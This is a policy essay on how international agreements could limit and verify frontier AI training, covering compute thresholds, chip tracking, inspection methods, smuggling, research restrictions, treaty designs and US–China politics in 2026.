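*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes computing power as much more "dual-use" than fissile material. A country has few peaceful reasons to want 100 kg of highly enriched uranium, whereas a company with 100,000 AI chips may be using them to answer customers' questions, and can switch them to training without altering the building. Finding the material is therefore often enough for a nuclear inspector, but an AI inspector who finds the chips still has to establish what they are being used for.

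The ability to copy weights also makes a single breach more serious. Unlike a state that has secretly made one bomb, a developer that has completed one forbidden training run can copy the result and run it on every suitable chip it owns, and inspectors who arrive later cannot count the copies.

### Where to set the threshold

Anyone writing a rule to limit AI training has to choose how much computation triggers it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing an international agreement. Four of them include a figure: a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a plan for a global "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

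| Proposal | Prohibited above | Licensed or monitored above | Rule for the size of a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for later training of an existing model) | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring from 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, ban above 10^19 |
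| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second, ban above 10^20 |

The compute thresholds in the four proposed bans differ by up to a factor of 1,000. The loosest, 10^27 FLOP, is only twice the estimate for Grok 4. If the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, they passed that threshold within about five months. All four proposals would therefore probably forbid today's largest runs. The strictest would come close to forbidding BLOOM, an openly released model from 2022 that took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

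A threshold's practical effect depends on how quickly a given group of chips can reach it. The table assumes 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip, the same rate as in the earlier H100 example.

| Chips | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000,000 | 25 seconds | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

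The first row helps explain the 16-chip rule in Scher and colleagues' draft. Someone with 16 chips would need about five years to break a ban at 10^24, so inspectors could reasonably ignore anyone with fewer. But 16 H100s cost only about $544,000 at the release price of $34,000 each. A 16-chip rule would therefore apply to university departments and small companies, while a ban at 10^27 would affect a few of the richest companies in the world.

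Existing laws use compute thresholds to trigger duties, not to prohibit anything. In the European Union, a developer that uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report large training runs until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that such rules rely on figures the developers report themselves, and that no government has set up an independent technical check.

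### Counting and locating chips

A verifier would first need a register of chips. Each chip would get an ID at the factory, and its owner would report every sale, move and scrapping. Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to show whether any were later removed. All of this uses existing technology. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, governments could start such inspections immediately if they agreed to admit the inspectors.

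Counting chips can reveal large discrepancies. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia's own checks had found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 went. A gap of that relative size in nuclear accounting would set off an international crisis, but no agency is responsible for investigating one in chips across borders.

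Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,500 km. Using several servers can narrow the area. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough for the whole world and cost less than $1 million over several years. The method depends on the key inside each chip staying secret, since anyone who extracted it could answer in the chip's place. It would show roughly where a chip is without revealing what it is doing, which some governments may find easier to accept than an on-site inspection.

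### Checking what declared chips compute

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can treat computation as a quantity to account for:

unexplained computation = chips × useful FLOP per second × seconds − computation verified as permitted

If the unexplained part is smaller than the threshold, the site cannot have carried out a forbidden run in that period. At the rate used above, 10,000 chips can do about 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, so inspectors would have to verify about 90% of the site's work to rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP that month. A site with a million chips can do about 10^27 FLOP, so they would have to verify 99.9%. If the ban instead began at 10^27 FLOP, the smaller site would hardly need checking, because it would take eight years to reach the threshold. A strict limit therefore requires far more accurate inspection than a loose one, and at many more places.

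Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and describe six ways of getting this information, which they call layers. Each layer is meant to work largely on its own, so that one can catch what another misses. They consider only operations that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected record of what it ran | Both sides must trust the chip's maker, and some existing chips might need replacing |
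| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment around the chips |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Inspectors check that the declared work adds up to the activity they measure | Nobody has yet solved some of the technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report a breach safely and in confidence | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
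| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie well |
| National intelligence | Each government uses its own spies and intercepts | Hard for a third party to confirm |

For the first three, inspectors would also have part of the computation rerun. The company declares what it ran, the inspectors pick some parts at random, and a separate computer centre that both sides trust runs them again. If the results match, the declaration was probably honest. The inspectors would never see the model itself. No such centre exists, and two rival governments would have to agree on who builds and guards it.

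Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It reduces all the traffic to short digital fingerprints and sends only those to the verifier. The company keeps the original data, and if the verifier later asks for a particular record, the fingerprint shows whether the company has altered it. If a share p of the records is false, checking k of them at random finds at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With one record in 1,000 false, 3,200 checks would find one 96% of the time, however much data the site handles.

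The design also removes the need for a processor that both sides trust, because each side can watch the other's equipment through passive optical splitters. A small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The design is meant to stop the results of a forbidden run from leaving the building unnoticed, so it also needs physical guards. It would not detect the run itself, and repeating AI computations exactly remains an unsolved problem.

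Simpler methods work when the operator is not trying to deceive. Software can already recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and processor activity, and in one set of tests it was right 95% of the time. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it. Another option is to restrict the connections between groups of chips, so that they can still answer users' questions but cannot efficiently share a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this one of the more promising ideas because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to a company's code.

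### Finding undeclared chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the verifier's job into three parts: keeping declared chips within the rules, making sure new chips enter the system, and finding chips already outside it. They conclude that the third will fail first as thresholds drop, because the other two deal with chips that somebody already knows about.

How easily outsiders can detect a data centre depends mostly on its size. One open-source project trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that outsiders can mostly detect sites down to about that size, and that below it a data centre soon looks like any other commercial building. They acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence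 agencies may do better. They also do not rule out that an owner trying to hide a site could keep one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents secret.

A site with 10,000 chips would need eight years to break a ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP, so satellites would probably be enough to enforce that limit unless a state had hidden a much larger site. The same site could break a ban at 10^24 FLOP in only three days, so a government enforcing the lower limit can't depend on spotting buildings and has to know where the chips went. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips rather than looking for data centres. Methods for spreading training over many sites are also improving, so the size of any one building is becoming a less reliable guide to what its owner could train.

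Sales records can be used to identify the owners of most AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of about 20 million chips to a named company by the end of 2025. Of the rest, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips without a known owner. Most of those are probably doing ordinary work for companies that haven't been identified, but their number is a rough upper limit on how many chips a secret project could have gathered by then.

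### Evidence from people

A hidden site needs builders, electricians, engineers and researchers, any of whom might reveal it. Suppose each person who knew about a secret training run had a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year would be about 87% if 100 people knew (1 − 0.98^100) and about 18% if ten did.

The 2% figure is invented, and the long secrecy of the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that it is too high for a state that punishes disclosure. A company in a democracy would find it harder to keep such a secret, since its staff can leave, talk to a journalist or move to a rival. So whistleblower programmes are likely to work best where the government wants to know about a breach. Baker and colleagues consider these programmes the layer closest to ready, because they need no new technology. They do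 need a law that protects whistleblowers, and someone abroad who can take reports from people whose own government is responsible for the breach.

### What governments could use now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Governments could already send inspectors, measure electricity, study trade data, require reports of large runs and ask cloud companies for billing records. Chip registers and location checks in software need engineering but no new science. Chips that reliably count their own operations, cryptographic proof of what a company trained, and built-in off switches need further research. Chips that start a run only after several governments have each approved it are speculative.

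The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would most need are thus the least developed. The same review cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to become widespread as companies replaced their hardware. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated more optimistically that engineers could design and test one type, a tamper-proof guard processor added to existing chips, in less than two years, but in April 2026 the newer review still listed that device as needing research. The slow progress may be due more to a lack of money and interest than to any technical barrier, but a government that wanted a limit in 2027 could not count on the device being ready.

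Giving inspectors access to a site can replace some of the missing technology. If technology cannot verify what the chips are doing, inspectors can live at the site, watch the equipment and read the logs. If doubt remains, the operator can switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the guarantee of last resort. This check is dependable but expensive, because the owner loses the use of hardware that may have cost billions of dollars. Giving inspectors access also exposes more secrets than a sealed device would.

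Ch'ps security may not need to be perfect. A state could probably break into a single chip in a specialised laboratory, but would struggle to break into thousands without leaving evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for seals that show tampering, as in nuclear safeguards, rather than tamper-proof chips. The larger worry is a weakness built into an entire production run, which inspectors could look for by taking sample chips apart.

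Some objections are political rather than technical. A remote off switch would give whoever held it power over other countries' hospitals, banks and armies as well as their AI laboratories. Countries that import chips have good reason to refuse any with a switch that only the US government could operate. A register of chips could also help an authoritarian government find and silence people it dislikes, and strict licensing might protect the largest companies from new competitors. Baker and colleagues share several of these concerns and would limit verification to very large operations and require several parties to approve any penalty. This narrower scope suits a ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP much better than a ban on those above 10^24.

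### More capability from less computation

Thresholds count computation because it is measurable, but people worry about what a model can do. The relation between the two changes every year. Researchers find better training methods, model designs and data, and a developer can then reach the same level of ability with fewer operations. If efficiency tripled every year:

computation needed after 3 years = 10^24 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 4 × 10^22 FLOP

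The group of 16 chips that once needed five years to reach that level of ability would then need about ten weeks. A limit meant to hold ability constant would have to fall by the same factor, so inspectors would have to cover many more owners.

Tripling each year is close to the usual estimate. *Compute & Hardware* cites Epoch AI's finding that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or 2.8-fold progress a year. The plausible range for the halving time is five to 14 months, so after three years, matching a 10^24 FLOP run would take between about 7 × 10^21 and 2 × 10^23 FLOP. The estimate comes from older language models, and progress may have sped up since AI began doing part of the research. A limit on training might slow progress by an unknown amount, because researchers test many of their ideas on large runs.

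Better chips add to the problem because they fit the same amount of computation into ever smaller buildings. The performance of a single AI chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. But the largest training runs are also growing, so a fixed threshold covers more and more commercial models. Some critics say the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations covers too many models, while others say it misses dangerous small ones.

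Developers also improve models after the main training run. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further for particular tasks, typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. A model can also give better answers without further training if it works on a question for longer. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A ban on large training runs would not affect any of this. Scher and colleagues address training after the main run with their separate, lower limit. Limiting how people run finished models would be much harder, because nearly every AI chip in the world runs them.

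These trends are a strong objection to relying on a compute threshold for decades, but a weaker one to using it for a few years. The most capable models still come from the companies with the most hardware, and efficiency gains help those companies too. If everyone stays below the same threshold, models will still become more capable as methods improve, but more slowly than if training runs also grew.

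### Chips already sold, smuggled or made in China

A tracking system that started tomorrow would begin with millions of untracked chips already in private hands. Their share of the world's computing power would shrink quickly if growth continued at its present pace and every new chip were registered, falling to half after nine months and about a sixteenth after three years. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically appears about four years after the chip's release. But older chips still work, and they can do more as training methods improve. Even a few thousand untracked chips would matter for a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

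Experience with export controls shows that many chips can evade restrictions. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025. That was about 3% of the world's total and perhaps a third of China's. American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips in one scheme. Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

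If all the smuggled chips were in one place, they could complete a 10^27 run in about six weeks, but they are scattered because dozens of dealers sold them in batches of a handful to several thousand. So many chips were smuggled partly because reselling them is legal inside China, whose government never agreed to the controls. Smuggling would be riskier under a limit that both the US and Chinese governments enforced, though the experience with CFCs suggests that it would not disappear.

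China's own chipmaking could eventually remove the chokepoint. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, cannot use TSMC, and its manufacturing is several steps behind. Its larger problem for now is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. It also expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Together, these ratios imply that Nvidia will produce about 200 times as much total computing power as Huawei in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, similarly concludes that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it at less than half of Nvidia's. Chinese developers also prefer Western chips for training because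 the software for domestic ones is less reliable.

The chokepoint therefore looks secure for several years, though perhaps not for much longer than it would take to develop and spread on-chip controls. Strict export controls may shorten that time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a game-theoretic study in which very strict controls led the rival to build its own industry sooner. This matters most if the United States and its allies impose a limit on China. If China joined an agreement, inspectors could count chips at its factories as they would at TSMC's.

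### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone with enough hardware run the models and train them further, and the developer cannot take them back. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in early December 2026 the best of these open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The gap varies by skill, and in October Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for hacking.

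A gap this short weakens any limit that applies only to the leading companies. If they stopped and the developers of open-weight models carried on, models as capable as theirs would be free to download by the following spring. A limit based on chips would cover open-weight developers too, because training a leading open-weight model also takes a large cluster, which inspectors would treat like any other. But inspectors could do nothing about models published before the limit began. Those models would remain available to everyone, along with any abilities people could add through a small amount of further training.

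## Combining norms and inspection to limit frontier training

Counting chips can reveal a very large training run, but AI models also improve through better methods and data, which a few people can develop on little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that a lasting halt would have to restrict research as well as computation, because progress in one would otherwise make up for limits on the other. It lists 28 ways to verify compliance with a ban on research. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose policy team wants to prevent superintelligence until people can build it safely.

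### Where inspection stops

Much of the research that improves AI uses too few chips to detect. Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, traced the new methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10^21 FLOP, which eight chips could complete in about four days. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

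Many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, so researchers need larger experiments to learn whether an idea is worth using. A secret team would therefore want time on a big cluster, where inspectors could check the training code for undeclared methods. Inspection would make new ideas hard to test and exploit, though it would not stop people from having them.

The table divides the work, mainly on the basis of Scher's list.

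| Activity | What inspectors could check | What would have to carry the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Chips, power use, network traffic, repeated samples of the work | Intelligence agencies, in case a site is hidden |
| Smaller runs at declared sites | Training code and data | Staff willing to report a false declaration |
| Small experiments | Almost nothing on undeclared chips | Criminal law, professional refusal, whistleblowers |
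| New algorithms | Research plans and papers, if researchers submit them | Funders, journals and employers |
| AI models doing research | Requests and answers, at monitored sites | Security that stops such models from spreading |
| Intent | Interviews, which people can mislead | Rules that forbid acts rather than aims |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that limits AI development. Anyone who exceeds those limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they were doing.

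### The work left to law and norms

Scher guesses that if governments made frontier research a crime, the effort going into it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, so the equivalent of 50 to 500 people would remain. If progress slowed in proportion, an efficiency improvement that now takes a year would take 10 to 100 years. But progress is uneven. One invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A few gifted people who ignored the law might make another such invention.

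Scher expects criminal law to create a stigma. With human cloning, disapproval came before the law, and American controls on encryption failed once industry stopped agreeing with them. Scher and colleagues would begin with funding and publication, and think that pushing dangerous research outside "accepted social norms" would have a large effect. They cite the pause on recombinant DNA as evidence that scientists may accept such limits. That pause delayed work in a small field before most of the industry existed, whereas a ban on AI research would require thousands of well-paid people to give up their work, possibly for decades. Governments could soften this by paying them to do something else, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists.

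Several of Scher's mechanisms would use a norm to produce evidence for inspectors. Five or more employees from different parts of a company could regularly sign a statement that the company was doing no forbidden research. If the statement were false, an engineer asked to sign it would have something specific to refuse. Full-time auditors could work inside the companies, as government inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Whistleblowers could receive a share of any fine. The US financial regulator pays them 10–30% of what it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also lists the polygraph, despite its poor scientific record, on the grounds that even a weak signal could prompt further questions.

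If AI models automate research, limits on frontier training would depend more on inspection and less on researchers' norms. A secret project now needs both experts and chips, but once models can do the research it will need only chips. Developers can copy those models easily, and a model may not resign or report the project as a person might. But governments could monitor everything a model writes, and this would raise far fewer objections than spying on people.

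### Mutual warning without a cap

The least restrictive of three possible designs would let companies train any model they liked, provided they gave notice. In the case Daley considers, the United States and China agree that anyone starting a training run above a certain size must declare it and let monitors follow it. Laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters would keep tamper-resistant records. A secretariat run jointly by the two governments would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if they did not match.

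This design should withstand commercial pressure fairly well, because a company that complies keeps its product and loses only some secrecy. Rivalry between states is a greater threat to it. Daley thinks the bargain makes sense only if both governments expect development to continue, neither expects a small lead to become permanent, and the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. A government that expected a decisive lead would have no reason to warn anyone. Technical change would also weaken the system, since models can gain abilities by reasoning for longer without a new training run, so the parties would have to keep revising what they monitored.

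If monitors find an undeclared run, Daley wants a rapid challenge procedure, followed by graduated penalties such as closer inspection or suspension of the parties' access to each other's markets. The parties would have agreed beforehand which breaches were serious. Since the run would have been legal if declared, the offence is concealment, and the rival would probably respond by speeding up its own work. Daley notes that if monitors find the run only after the developer has copied the finished model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

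### How demands for proof can defeat an agreement

Daley's central argument is that the obstacles to verification make one another worse. If China, fearing espionage, agreed to release only monthly totals of chip use, American analysts could not rule out a hidden training run from those totals, and opponents of the agreement in Washington would use that doubt to demand hourly records. Hourly records would reveal more about China's laboratories and computing capacity, so Chinese officials would become more afraid of spying and want to release less, which would create new doubts in Washington.

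Better technology can worsen the conflict between transparency and security. Software that finds a forbidden training run in a set of records can also work out how often a laboratory experiments, or how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could store the records and analyse them years later with more capable AI. Coe and Vaynman treat balancing transparency and security as a condition that a deal must meet at a given time. In Daley's account, each attempt to meet that condition can make it harder to meet the next time.

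Daley proposes two remedies. The first, "filterability", means that the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Chemical weapons inspectors already use a simple version, with analysers set to recognise only the chemicals relevant to the treaty. Researchers have reduced leakage in six narrow AI verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole system could protect secrets from a hostile state.

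The second remedy is to test doubts before politicians can exploit them. Experts whom both sides trust would test possible ways of cheating under agreed assumptions, have others repeat the tests, and publish how uncertain the results were. Opponents could then no longer defeat a treaty by describing an untested loophole. For the nuclear test ban, an international group of scientists spent two decades on such joint work. AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises. Daley expects these measures to slow the feedback loop but not break it. In 1963 they could have answered doubts about detection, but not other objections to a test ban.

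### Licensing above a threshold

A licensing system would let a regulator refuse to allow a training run as well as know about it. Before training, a company would say which chips it meant to use, how much computation it needed and how it would protect the finished model. Inspectors would then check that the run matched the licence. Two of the proposals described earlier, *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's, would require licences for runs above 10^25 FLOP and ban those above 10^27.

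Scher and colleagues give the most detailed rules for such a licence, although for much smaller runs. The developer would have to submit all its training code and data and use only methods from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. The international authority could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. A purely national system would need only one regulator, which would make it faster but less reassuring to foreign governments.

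Under a licensing system, a regulator can impose a penalty large enough to matter to a rich company. If a breach would gain Anthropic a hypothetical $1 billion, and the regulator had an even chance of discovering it, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion to deter the company. California's fines fall far short of that, but a 16-day ban on sales would be enough, given Anthropic's second-quarter revenue of about $126 million a day.

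The weakness of licensing is that a government afraid of falling behind a rival could approve every application. The country would then keep racing even though its companies obeyed the rules. A national licence also cannot bind a developer that rents chips abroad. Governments with licensing systems could refuse to sell chips to countries without them, much as members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members. Licensing adapts to technical change more easily than a treaty does, because a regulator can lower the threshold without renegotiation. But each reduction would cover more developers and require more inspectors.

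A regulator that found an unlicensed training run could immediately seal the cluster, seize the weights, start a prosecution and order the company to stop. It would then have to find out whether anyone had copied the model. If the run were in another country, the regulator could do little beyond cutting off chips and trade.

### The drafted prohibition

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would forbid new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, far below today's largest. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council, which other powerful states might join. Within 120 days, every member would have to move all clusters larger than 16 H100s to declared sites or have them monitored where they are. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, for instance to run existing models, but would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any of them.

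The research limits would stop better methods from making the threshold useless. Members would forbid work that made general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as the design of more efficient AI chips. They could not fund, publish or teach the forbidden research. Work on medical AI, self-driving cars and other specialised systems could continue, in some cases with exemptions from the training limit. Officials would interview former AI researchers and keep track of where they worked.

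This design faces the strongest commercial pressure because it bans the improvements that AI companies compete to sell. On paper, it also has the most complete plan for handling technical change, but that plan depends on the part of the design that inspectors are least able to check. It could overcome state rivalry only if both governments feared superintelligence more than they feared each other. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

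If one member accused another of a breach, the accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council could order an inspection, with access within 24 hours, and then call for sanctions or demand that the offender give up hardware. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or bomb the site, and the others would agree not to retaliate. In an emergency, a member could skip the earlier steps.

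A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in one to three days, before the explanation was due under this timetable. The low threshold partly makes up for this, because the same site would need about four years to match the estimated size of the Grok 4 run, unless secret research had produced much better methods. The United States or China could also veto an inspection of its own territory, because the council acts only by consensus. By contrast, a government accused under the Chemical Weapons Convention can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of the council sides with it.

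The other side could still gather its own intelligence and threaten force. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent. Those strikes damaged the plants, but inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. A strike on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war.

The three designs could also be stages of one process. Scher and colleagues sketch a possible path in which the two governments first issue a joint declaration and promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or banks. Next, they exchange yearly confidential reports on their most important AI systems and give notice of large training runs, which is close to Daley's mutual warning. They agree on limits only after testing the monitoring.

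### How a leading state might reassure the others

Without a limit on training, rivals might attack a state to stop it from gaining a large lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper is about restraint in using AI rather than training it, but it is relevant to training limits because a government that feels safe has less reason to race in secret.

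A country's promise not to use a lead in AI aggressively is hard to believe for two reasons. Once it had overwhelming power, the country could ignore penalties that restrain it today, and its leaders or their aims could change. Suppose, for illustration, that using the lead aggressively would be worth 100 units to an aggressive government. If the government spends 10 units now to show good faith, those units are gone whatever it does later, so aggression is still worth 100 more than restraint. If breaking a public promise would damage its reputation by 10 units, aggression is still worth 90 more. Only a loss of more than 100 units from acting aggressively would change its choice.

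Patell and Guest therefore consider a forfeit, in which the United States would keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could destroy them if the United States broke its word. They doubt that any politically acceptable forfeit would be large enough, since powerful AI might make its owner immensely rich. Another option is to build AI systems that cannot or will not help with such an attack. Nobody knows how to do this reliably, and rivals would also need proof that no secret systems existed. Proving this would require much of the same chip tracking as limiting training.

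Smaller measures, such as more congressional control over first strikes, might still help. Rivals may doubt that a decisive lead is possible or that the United States would abuse one, so a little more reassurance could be enough to prevent a war.

### The political position in December 2026

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but nothing they have announced limits training. At a September summit they agreed to set up a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was to meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk but expected competition to hinder cooperation.

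On 19 November the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its controls on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The US treasury secretary described a further understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. Patell and Guest consider this kind of promise about use weak evidence on its own, because it is easy to make.

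On the day of the Shenzhen summit, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. American practice is stricter than his statement suggests. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that the administration in effect already approves advanced models before release, and that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

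Members of Congress have proposed several laws.

| Bill | Main power | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Permanent ban on superintelligence | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| FRONTIER Act | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Companies need approval before releasing advanced models | Independent organisations |
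| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government sets safety standards, can block releases and can limit the growth of capabilities | Government evaluators inside the companies |

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the first bill, which would ban AI "superintelligence", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Its new Cabinet-level department would police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered developers whose training runs exceeded 10^26 operations, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Under the act, a new Commerce Department official would license the independent organisations (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026).

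Of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare, only the SAFE AI Act comes close to limiting frontier training. It would let a federal agency restrict the "inputs to the development of frontier models", which could include computation, and require human oversight of automated research. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. It has one Republican sponsor, and neither of the other two bills, FRONTIER and MONITOR, has formal support from both parties.

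A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the government track how far AI systems can develop their successors. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for tools to control the pace of such work.

The bills have become less favourable to companies that want a single set of national rules. A Senate draft in September would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

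### Objections and replies

A halt to frontier training could delay AI advances that would save lives. About 60 million people die each year, and if better AI would have prevented 1% of those deaths, a ten-year halt would mean 6 million more deaths. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up benefits, though people could still use existing models. They reply that many experts see about a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction. Counting only people now alive, the halt would save more lives than it lost if it reduced that chance by more than about 0.075 percentage points (6 million out of 8 billion). If AI would have prevented 10% of deaths, the threshold would be 0.75 points. People who think extinction very unlikely, or doubt that a halt would prevent it, can reasonably reject the halt. The objection hardly applies to mutual warning, which lets companies carry on.

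Limiting AI would also concentrate power. Under the MIRI draft, two governments could set the rules for everyone, and officials would watch researchers who had committed no crime. Scher warns that governments could use several of the mechanisms for political repression. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company might build a superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. That is a good reply if superintelligence is near and would obey its owners. It does not justify giving inspectors more power than they need, and filterability would be one way to limit what they learn.

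Open societies might comply while closed ones cheated. American engineers can talk to journalists and sue their employers, whereas the Soviet Union hid a germ-weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. Offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families would help only those who could get a message out. Counting chips offers more protection, because China has only about a tenth of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and a secret project there would start with a small part of that. China would also suspect the United States, which has far more chips it could hide. No design for limiting training deals well with a small, disciplined state laboratory that finds a much more efficient method.

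A government that expects to win the race may see no reason to stop. Daley concedes that this is true even of mutual warning, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. But to count on winning, the leader must be confident that it can both keep its lead and control what it builds. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A lead that short is less worth protecting, but a fairly small amount of cheating could also reverse it.

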